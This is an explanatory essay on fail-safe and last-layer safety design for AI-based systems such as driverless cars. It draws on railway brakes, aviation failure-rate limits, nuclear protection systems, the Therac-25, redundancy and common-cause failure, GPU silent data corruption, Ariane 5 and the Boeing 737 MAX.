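# Fail-safe design for AI systems that can endanger lives

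## What fail-safe means and how engineers measure safety

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that, when part of it fails, it ends up in a condition that does not endanger people. Railways adopted the practice in the nineteenth century, and lifts, nuclear reactors and factory machinery depend on it today. Engineers now face the same task with systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as driverless cars, some medical devices and robots that work near people. These systems learn some of their behaviour from data instead of following written rules, so it is hard to list in advance how they can fail. Engineers approach the task with older vocabulary and numbers, which come mostly from trains, aircraft and chemical plants.

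### The railway air brake

In the simplest kind of air brake, a compressor on the locomotive sends air down a pipe, and the pressure pushes the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose bursts, the pressure is lost and the train has no brakes. George Westinghouse, the American engineer who patented an air brake in 1869, reversed this arrangement so that a loss of pressure applies the brakes. In the Westinghouse automatic brake, every car carries its own tank of compressed air, and a pipe runs the length of the train. Full pressure in the pipe fills the tanks and keeps the brakes off. When the pressure in the pipe drops below that in a car's tank, a valve on the car lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder, and the brakes go on. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose or a break between cars also lets air out, so the cars brake even if nobody has noticed the damage.

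This works because a train has an obvious safe state, a standstill, and the failure itself stops the train using energy already stored on each car. The system doesn't need a sensor to detect the burst hose or a computer to choose a response. Many nuclear reactors use the same idea. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and if the power fails, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction.

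The brake is fail-safe only against some failures. A slow leak can empty the pipe without setting off the emergency brake, as happened in the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster in Quebec in 2013. A driver who brakes many times in quick succession can drain the tanks. Each car also has cocks that railway workers close before they uncouple the hoses, and if somebody forgets to open them again, the cars behind no longer respond to the driver. Cocks left closed caused eight of the eleven accidents in one early tally from New Zealand. Even a brake that works as designed can do damage, since an emergency stop may lock the wheels of empty freight cars and eventually derail them. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) report in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that the International Atomic Energy Agency likewise regards a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind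 of failure in a stated situation.

### From fault to harm

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between fault, error and failure, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A fault is a defect, or more exactly whatever people judge to be the cause of the problem. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure happens when that state makes the system's outward behavior wrong.

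Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in the formula for a car's braking distance, and the mistake matters only on wet roads. The bad line of code is the fault, and it lies dormant on dry roads. On the first wet road, the computer stores a distance that is too short, and that number is the error. The failure occurs when the car brakes too late. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong number before using it or a backup part supplies the right one.

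"As it should" refers to the system's purpose, not its specification. A car that follows its specification exactly and still hits a cyclist has failed, and the fault is in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues add that people may recognise such failures only afterwards, from the consequences. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) instead follows an international vocabulary in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, the reverse of the order Avižienis and colleagues use.

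A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car drifting across a lane boundary with another car alongside. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. The word "unreasonable" implies a threshold, and engineers call a state safe if its risk is below that threshold. Stolte and colleagues concede that a lawyer might want the risk to be zero.

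Safety is also separate from doing the job well. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car with a functional requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the functional requirement every time and still cause crashes.

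### Stopping, falling silent and carrying on

A fail-safe system, like the train, stops performing its function and moves to a defined condition in which it stays safe. A fail-silent system delivers correct output or none. This is mostly useful for a part inside a larger system, because the other parts can usually handle a missing answer better than a wrong one that looks right. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is nearly fail-silent. After a fault it shuts down and the driver still has ordinary steering and brakes, but it also switches on a warning light. Stolte and colleagues doubt that a part with no output at all exists. They drop the term "fail-silent" and treat silence as another defined condition.

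A fail-operational system keeps performing its function in full after a failure. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Two electric motors push the same steering rack, and their forces add up. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism makes it go slack, so motor A, taken alone, has failed safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the force the car needs, and fail-degraded if B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving.

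Stolte and colleagues write a system's response to a combination of faults f as o(f). The value is 1 if the system stays safe and keeps doing its job, 0 if it stays safe but stops doing its job, and −1 otherwise. Fail-safe means o(f) = 0. Fail-operational means o(f) = 1 with performance at or above the normal level, and fail-degraded means o(f) = 1 with performance below it. Each label describes the response to a particular combination of faults, so a single combination that the designers did not cover is enough to make the label false for the system as a whole. To call a whole system fail-safe, an engineer would have to know every combination of faults, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least".

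### Random and systematic failures

Relay contacts corrode and bearings wear, causing what engineers call random failures. Nobody can say when a particular relay will fail, but with thousands in service an engineer can measure how often they fail and, if the failures are independent, calculate how often two will fail together. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines random failures as those that occur at a random time and result from degradation of the hardware. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, objected that this definition looks incomplete, since a few stray photons can change a bit in memory. The objection seems fair, because nothing has degraded in that case, and Khlaaf counts radiation among the causes of random failure.

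A systematic failure has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. It happens again whenever the same conditions recur. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia lists typical triggers: a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, bad sensor data or an operator's typing mistake.

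Software has only systematic failures. A program is a list of instructions, and instructions do not corrode. The ten-thousandth copy is identical to the first, and in the same internal state with the same inputs it will go wrong in the same way. Some software failures do look like chance. Khlaaf mentions the race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same stored value at the same moment. It may show up once in several months, depending on tiny differences in timing, but the cause was in the design from the first day. (If a memory chip flips a bit, the program misbehaves as well, but then the hardware has failed.)

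For this reason, Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure software safety with methods made for random failures, and thinks that trying to do so distracts from the design problems that cause software to fail. Engineers can still estimate how often the triggering conditions occur in use, but this rate depends on both the program and its surroundings, so it changes when the surroundings change.

Systematic failures are a significant problem. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes IEC 61508, cites a British study of 34 incidents in which control systems failed at chemical plants and in machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation in 6%. So almost two thirds of the failures originated before the equipment entered service, rather than from parts wearing out. The sample is small and doesn't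 cover cars or aircraft.

### One failure in a billion hours

No machine is perfectly safe, so engineers state safety as a rate, such as dangerous failures per hour of operation. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guidance on the systems of large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
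|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The limit in the last row, one in a billion per flight hour, comes from the rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur even once in the service life of all aircraft of a type. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each of which flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly 100 × 3,000 × 33 hours, or about 10⁷. Suppose also that the aircraft has ten subsystems and that each can fail catastrophically in ten ways, which makes 100 failure conditions. For all of them together to occur no more than about once in 10⁷ hours, their combined rate must not exceed 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing this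 rate equally among the conditions gives each a limit of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The numerical limit is less strict than the rule. At exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, any one condition has about a 1% chance of occurring in the life of the fleet. But the expected number of occurrences across all 100 conditions is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft instead of 100 would fly about 5 × 10⁸ hours, and the expected count for a single condition at the limit would be one half. The limit makes sense as a ceiling for each failure condition in a calculation, but it would be a weak guarantee for a large fleet.

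The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition dates from the 1960s. The British authorities who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a total limit of 10⁻⁷ for those systems. Analysing every hazard to show that the total stayed below this limit proved impractical, so they assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

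The FAA does not treat these probabilities as targets for the accident rate, and a good number alone does not satisfy it. Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA calls this the fail-safe design concept. The term is broader here than in railways because an aircraft in the air cannot simply stop, so it includes backup systems that keep a function going. For design mistakes, the FAA relies on development assurance rather than probabilities. This is a disciplined process of writing, checking and testing requirements, and it is stricter where the possible consequences are worse.

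Many protective systems act only when something else has gone wrong, so a failure rate per hour suits them less well. IEC 61508 sorts their functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how much each function reduces a risk. Level 1 means a reduction by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level adds another factor of ten, up to 100,000 at the top of level 4. For example, a level 1 function with a factor of 80 reduces the frequency of a fatal accident from once in 10 years to once in 800 years. Such a function may fail about once in every 80 times it has to act, a chance called the probability of failure on demand. The level applies to a whole function, such as "open this valve within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar", and so covers the sensor, the computer and the valve together. According to the IEC, systematic failures were the reason for introducing the levels.

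### Learned components

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, which is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple formula to the sum and passes on the result. In a network for a car's camera, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and one of the outputs may be a score for "pedestrian". The weights start out arbitrary, so the scores are useless at first. A training program then runs the network on a great many images that people have labelled with the right answer, measures the error in the scores and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Engineers write the training program, choose the images and decide on the layout of the layers. They leave the rule for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post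 to training, because nobody knows how to write one that works well enough. The resulting rule exists only as the combined effect of millions or even billions of weights.

Like other software, a neural network does not wear out. It gives the same output for the same input and weights, provided the hardware is sound and the calculation includes no deliberate randomness. Its failures are therefore systematic, and every copy shares them. But when the network misses a pedestrian, an engineer will not find a wrong line of code to correct.

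## What a last-level guarantee would have to promise

If engineers cannot trace a neural network's mistakes to specific lines, they cannot be sure they have removed every dangerous one. Trapp's *Why Safety Matters*, an essay for the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, calls safe machine learning technically infeasible today and concludes that engineers can only try to make the whole system safe around an unsafe learned part. The strongest form of that aim is a last-level guarantee, the claim that a final layer of protection prevents harm even when everything before it has failed.

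"Last-level" here means the last layer of protection that can act before anyone is harmed, whatever its number in a particular industry. The term does not come from the safety standards, and industries count their layers differently. The French nuclear regulator, ASNR, describes five levels of defence for nuclear plants, each taking over when the one before it fails. Slides from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, place a reactor's control and protection systems at only the second level.

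### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six people massive overdoses of radiation. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's appendix to a textbook on software safety, relies on lawsuits, letters and government records because nobody officially investigated the accidents.

The machine fired a beam of electrons in one of two modes. For shallow tumours it used the electrons directly, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper ones it used a beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out and weakened the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing weakened it before it reached the patient.

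An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the checks.

In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and corrected the entry. The screen confirmed the settings, but when she switched on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The display also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Simulations later put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The patient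 died of complications five months later.

The display understated the dose because the beam had saturated the sensors that measured it. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

The Therac-20 had the same software error that caused the Tyler accident on the Therac-25, but it injured nobody because its interlocks stopped the beam. This is close to a controlled comparison. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, observe that fixing each bug as it was found did not make the Therac-25 safe, and conclude that the whole system has to be safe despite software errors. AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and cuts the beam after one pulse. But the practice that led to the accidents continued.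 Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a review thirty years on, found that engineers were still often replacing hardware backups with software, or putting software in control of the backups that remained.

### Six conditions

For a last-level guarantee to be true, six things have to be true together.

1. The designers have identified every hazard. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, doubt that this is possible for a machine in an open environment such as a public road, because nobody can specify the environment completely and it changes over time. The city of San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A layer that only prevents collisions would do nothing about those.

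2. The system detects each dangerous failure. The Therac-25's sensors read low at the moment when the dose was highest. A driverless car can go wrong in a similar way, because its safety checks compare a planned movement with the car's world model, its internal picture of the surroundings. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out, a check against a faulty model does no good. If the model lacks the pedestrian, the plan to drive through that spot passes.

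3. Detection leaves time to act. At Tyler the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was out of order, but a working intercom would not have prevented the first overdose, which was over in less than a second. It might have prevented the second.

4. A safe state exists and the system can reach it. This was the easy part for the Therac-25, since a radiotherapy machine is safe once the beam is off. A reactor is harder, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction has stopped. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Fukushima as a case where a complete shutdown needed expert operators as well as automatic equipment.

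5. The last layer shares no cause of failure with what it protects. In the Therac-25, one computer both moved the turntable and checked its position. Separate computers would not settle the matter either, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that two layers fail independently.

6. The last layer itself almost never fails. "Layer" has to include a lot here. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, ONR, counts as part of a safety system everything that detects the fault, makes the decision and carries out the action, along with any supporting service whose loss would impair it. An excellent valve behind a poor sensor makes a poor layer.

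### How rarely the last layer may fail

Call an occasion on which harm will follow unless the last layer acts a dangerous demand. If such demands arrive at a rate d, and the layer has a probability of failure on demand p, then the rate of harm h is roughly

h ≈ d × p

Suppose a driverless machine's learned model makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 hours, so that d = 10⁻³ per hour, and the target is one harm in a billion hours, so that h = 10⁻⁹. Then p = 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, which means the layer may fail at most once in a million demands, ten times stricter than the top of the IEC 61508 scale.

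A designer can also improve the model. If the model makes a dangerous error only once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years of continuous operation), a layer that fails once in 10,000 demands is enough.

The formula also shows why one unmet condition voids the promise. Suppose the emergency brake never fails, but the system notices only 99% of the model's dangerous errors. The brake never engages for the other 1%, so p for the whole layer is 10⁻² and the harm rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times the target. Or suppose detection is perfect for every hazard on the designers' list, but one dangerous error in a thousand involves an unlisted hazard. The layer does nothing about those errors, so p is at least 10⁻³. When the probabilities of missing an error, reacting too late, finding no safe state and so on are small, p is roughly their sum, so the largest dominates.

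The backup's failure probability, p, also has to refer to the demands that the model's errors actually create. A backup might fail once in a million times on ordinary obstacles in daylight but far more often in the low sun that caused the model's error.

Leveson objects to any calculation of this kind for software. In her 2017 review she argues that nobody can put a probability on a specific software flaw, and that anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it instead. In the accident investigations she knows from thirty years of work, someone had always used a probabilistic assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not occur. She prefers the practice of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable facts and therefore excludes probabilities about the future. The navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme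 began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme covered.

Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) disagree in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report to Britain's nuclear safety advisers. They argue that engineers cannot avoid probabilities, even though software failures are systematic, because nobody knows when a triggering input will next arrive or which untried inputs would cause a failure. They seem right about the formula, because it only specifies how good a layer would have to be. Leveson's complaint applies when somebody treats that requirement as already achieved. Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, recalls that Bev Littlewood was already asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a requirement of 10⁻⁹ for its computer-controlled aircraft into a claimed fact. AECL had even less evidence for its figure of 10⁻¹¹.

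### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast, gives an idea of the failure rates engineers have managed to justify. Its primary protection system, which shuts down the reactor when something goes wrong, runs on about 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reports that the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The experts who weighed the evidence agreed that it supported only one in 1,000. A reassessment of the safety case for the whole plant found that this rate was acceptable.

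That is a thousand times less demanding than the one in a million in the example above. With a layer as good as Sizewell's, the machine in the example would cause harm once in a million hours. A thousand such machines in constant use would cause harm about once every six weeks.

The lower figure is acceptable at Sizewell B partly because the plant has a second, much simpler system, hard-wired and without software, which was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying the two figures gives one joint failure in ten million demands, but only if the systems fail independently, and only for faults that both of them cover. However, in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the minister Michael Spicer explained that the computer system would protect against all faults and the secondary system only against the "less unlikely" ones.

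Littlewood describes a more careful way to combine a complex layer with a simple one. It starts from the possibility that the simple system contains no design fault at all. If so, the pair never fails. If not, assume the worst, namely that the simple system fails on exactly the demands that defeat the complex one. Then

P(both fail) = P(complex system fails, given that the simple one is imperfect) × P(simple system is imperfect)

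If imperfection in the simple system does not make failure of the complex one more likely, the first factor is the complex system's ordinary probability of failure. If that probability is 10⁻⁴ and there is a 1% chance that the simple system is imperfect, the result is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, the figure the example requires. The assumption about imperfection is easier to accept than the usual one, that the two systems fail on unrelated occasions. But the backup must be simple enough for engineers to be 99% sure it is perfect, and it must also be adequate for every dangerous demand. A backup that has to recognise pedestrians is unlikely to meet both requirements.

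In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone can currently justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system. If a plant needs two different systems for its most important safety functions and one uses a computer, ONR expects the other not to. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because the networks can behave unpredictably and people cannot readily validate their recommendations. That reasoning still applies to a last layer of protection.

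### Control, limitation and shutdown

Nuclear engineers rely on more than the last layer of protection. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three systems. A control system runs the plant from minute to minute. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system brings it back while it keeps operating. If that fails, the shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system carries the guarantee, and engineers hold it to a much higher standard of proof than the other two.

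In the formula, the limitation system reduces d and the shutdown system has a low p. The limitation system is worth having even if nobody can say exactly how reliable it is, because almost every time it works, it prevents an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive.

In a real design, the levels may not be fully separate. EDF's *General architecture of the Instrumentation and Control systems* (2012), part of the safety report for the EPR, a type of nuclear reactor, assigns both routine control of the reactor core and the limitation functions to the same digital system. EDF's *Class 2 instrumentation and control systems* (2012) gives a partial reactor trip as an example of what that system can order. A separate protection system orders the full trip. EDF added a non-computerised backup, in case all the computerised functions are lost, to meet the reliability figures for the safety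 systems as a whole. Several systems may send conflicting commands to the same pump or valve, so the design also includes equipment that selects the command with the highest safety priority.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar set of layers for driverless cars: an AI that drives, a second AI that handles only safety, and conventionally engineered emergency braking at the bottom. The parts that check and override the driving AI are called guards. The emergency braking can be crude because the layers above it should make its interventions rare.

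### How safe is safe enough

The target of one harm in a billion hours comes from aviation, and people disagree about what the target for AI should be.

A target of zero deaths, which some people want, would rule out every machine that moves. Trapp comes close to asking for this in writing that technical progress never justifies risking lives, because cyclists and pedestrians near a driverless car bear a risk that they did not choose. But Trapp leaves it to society to set a threshold above zero. Under British law, Littlewood and colleagues explain, some risks are too high to permit except in extraordinary circumstances. Below that level, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. This principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", avoids an arbitrary number, but it is hard to apply to software because somebody has to estimate how much safer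 each improvement would make the system.

A second view is that a machine only needs to be safer than the people it replaces. Human drivers are involved in about 35,000 deaths a year in the United States, so cars that were twice as safe could save about 17,500 lives a year if they replaced all the others. On this view, anyone who demands a stricter standard has to justify the deaths that occur before cars meet it. Trapp also compares new cars with today's risk, but requires that they not make the road more dangerous for any group. A lower average risk can hide added danger to one group, for example if passengers become much safer and cyclists slightly less safe.

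Bloomfield and Rushby report wide agreement that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. The main reason they give is the public's likely reaction. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that with about 3,200 road deaths a year in Germany, even 320 caused by driverless cars "would be a disaster". They also mention Cruise, which lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, although the company's poor initial response probably contributed. Trapp goes further, and would consider trading deaths against lives saved only where the lives saved outnumber the deaths by several orders of magnitude, and perhaps not even then.

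An executive's opinion and one incident are weak evidence for a factor of 100 or more. They support a prediction about what people will tolerate, but they don't show that a death caused by a machine is 100 times worse than one caused by a driver. Still, a company that ignores the prediction may not be allowed to operate for long.

How reliable the last layer must be depends heavily on the target. Human drivers in the United States have slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 25 miles per hour. (Bloomfield and Rushby give 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for a target ten times stricter, which appears to be a mistake, since a billion miles at that speed takes 40 million hours.) The table assumes, as before, that the model makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and that every such error is fatal if the last layer fails.

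| Target | Fatal accidents per hour | Permitted failures of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 4,000 demands |
| 10 times safer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 40,000 |
| 100 times safer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1,000 times safer | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 4 million |
| No deaths | 0 | none |

Only the first row is within the one-in-10,000 limit that ONR considers justifiable for a single computer-based system. ONR's limit does not bind car makers, but it reflects long experience with software far simpler than a neural network. If the last layer were at that limit, a car 100 times safer than a human driver would need a model that makes a dangerous error at most once in 40,000 hours, or about a million miles.

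## Redundancy against faulty hardware, and why copies do not cure design errors

An engineer who needs a lower failure rate than one system can offer might install several. If a single channel (a sensor, a computer and whatever the computer controls) fails once in 10,000 demands, three channels seem very unlikely to fail together. This redundancy protects well against worn or damaged hardware, but much less against design mistakes, because every copy contains them.

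### Lockstep, error correction and voting

In a lockstep processor, two cores execute the same instructions on the same inputs, and a small circuit compares their outputs at every step. Designers often run the second core a few clock cycles behind the first, so that a brief electrical disturbance doesn't hit both at the same point in the calculation. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so the usual response is to stop or restart both, which makes the pair close to fail-silent.

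Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If radiation flips one bit, the memory uses the pattern of mismatched check bits to identify the flipped bit and flip it back. If two bits flip, the memory can detect the error but not repair it.

Two-out-of-three voting lets a system carry on after a failure. Three channels do the same job, and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. The arrangement fails only if two or three channels fail at once. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give the probability of this for independent channels that each fail with probability p:

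P = 3p² − 2p³

There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails with probability p². The second term corrects for the case where all three channels fail, which the first term counts three times. With p = 10⁻⁴, the result is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 3 in 100 million. (This leaves out failures of the voter, which has to be much simpler than the channels.)

Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical failures are independent if the channels have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. Even then, a single cause may disable all the channels. Knight and Leveson note in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that one aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

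Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that takes out all three channels. These common-cause failures occur with probability 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, and voting can do nothing about them. The other 99% still have to coincide by chance, which adds 3 × (9.9 × 10⁻⁵)², or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The total is about one in a million, some 34 times worse than the figure for fully independent channels. The 1% is only an illustration, but the result depends on it heavily:

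| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that the voting system fails |
|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

At 1%, common causes already account for about 97% of the total, so a fourth or fifth channel would make almost no difference. In the last row, three computers run the same faulty program and are exactly as unreliable as one computer.

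### Chips that compute wrongly without warning

Some chips give wrong answers without any sign of an error, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. The usual cause is wear or a manufacturing defect that testing missed, and the errors may appear only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads. Most of the evidence comes from data centres, which run enough chips for rare faults to turn up.

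*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two companies that train large language models (LLMs). Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Google estimated one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini model. Meta's figure equals one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each GPU. That is about 300 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition, although most wrong numbers in a car's computer would not be catastrophic. The true rate of corruption is probably higher, because Meta could count only the cases it noticed.

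*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis of Meta's fleet that found silent corruption on about one machine in 1,000. The problem affects more than one make of chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the faults Meta's engineers had to resolve when they began training on AMD processors as well as NVIDIA ones.

Ma and colleagues took 15 defective machines that had failed a cloud company's checks and paired each with a healthy one running the same training job. The healthy machines agreed exactly on every calculation, so any difference came from the defect. Three of the 15 showed no errors in the first experiment. On the worst machine, almost 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while another machine got fewer than one in a hundred trillion wrong. The errors came in bursts, separated by long periods when the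 machine computed correctly. A defective machine could therefore pass a short test, and some of these machines had passed their checks before they went into use.

The defects mostly had a mild effect on training, changing each adjustment of the model's weights by about 5% at most. But the models still drifted towards different weights from those trained on the healthy machines, and in some later training runs the errors ruined the weights completely.

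The effect of a wrong bit depends on its position. Computers store a fractional number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the mantissa changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. In a neural network, the small change would almost always disappear in the sums that follow, but the huge number could outweigh every other input to a unit.

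In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 processor, collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and injected such patterns into 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated infrequent faults, but faults in certain circuits, and with certain number formats, made training fail completely even at moderate rates.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, found that software checks for impossible values, such as infinity or "not a number", would catch very little silent corruption. They took a detailed model of a data-centre GPU, set one point in its circuits to be stuck at 0 or 1, ran 63 small test programs, and repeated this for many points. About 25,000 of the simulations ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a crash, a hang or an error that the hardware detected, so when a defect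 had any effect, it was silent almost half the time. Only 1% of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number". About half were zeros, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers.

Error-correcting memory doesn't solve this problem either. It protects stored data, but Tung and colleagues placed their faults in the logic that does the calculating, and the memory would store a wrong result unchanged. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors involved a single bit, so the many experiments that flip one bit at a time don't represent defective GPUs well. Tung and colleagues say reliable detection takes twice the computing, because two processors have to do the same work and compare results. Correcting the errors takes three processors.

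All of these measurements come from data centres, and the experiments concern training. A car runs a network that has already been trained. There, a flipped bit in an intermediate result affects one camera image, while a flipped bit in a stored weight affects every image until the computer reloads the weights. In both data centres and cars, comparing the results of two chips will expose the fault, because the second chip is unlikely to have the same defect. But if the network has learned to mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post, both chips will produce the same error even though the hardware is working correctly, and the comparison will not reveal it.

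### Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The first Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software to measure its movement and orientation. One was in use while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software came almost unchanged from Ariane 5's smaller predecessor, Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

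The programmers had found seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these values would stay small enough. That reasoning was wrong for the variable that caused this error, and nobody had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory.

The backup unit failed first. No more than 72 milliseconds later, the active unit failed for the same reason. It then sent a diagnostic message, which the main computer read as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, the rocket turned sharply into the airflow, and it began to break apart.

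The units shut down because their specification required them to stop the processor after any software exception. This fail-silent rule makes sense if exceptions come from broken hardware and a sound backup is waiting, but here it left the rocket with no guidance. The Inquiry Board blamed a culture that addressed only random hardware failures. It pointed out that the rule had switched off two healthy units that could have kept supplying their best estimate of the rocket's orientation.

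On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing at too steep an angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so it did not use the redundancy already on board. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS responded to the readings as its designers had specified, so the crashes required no software malfunction.

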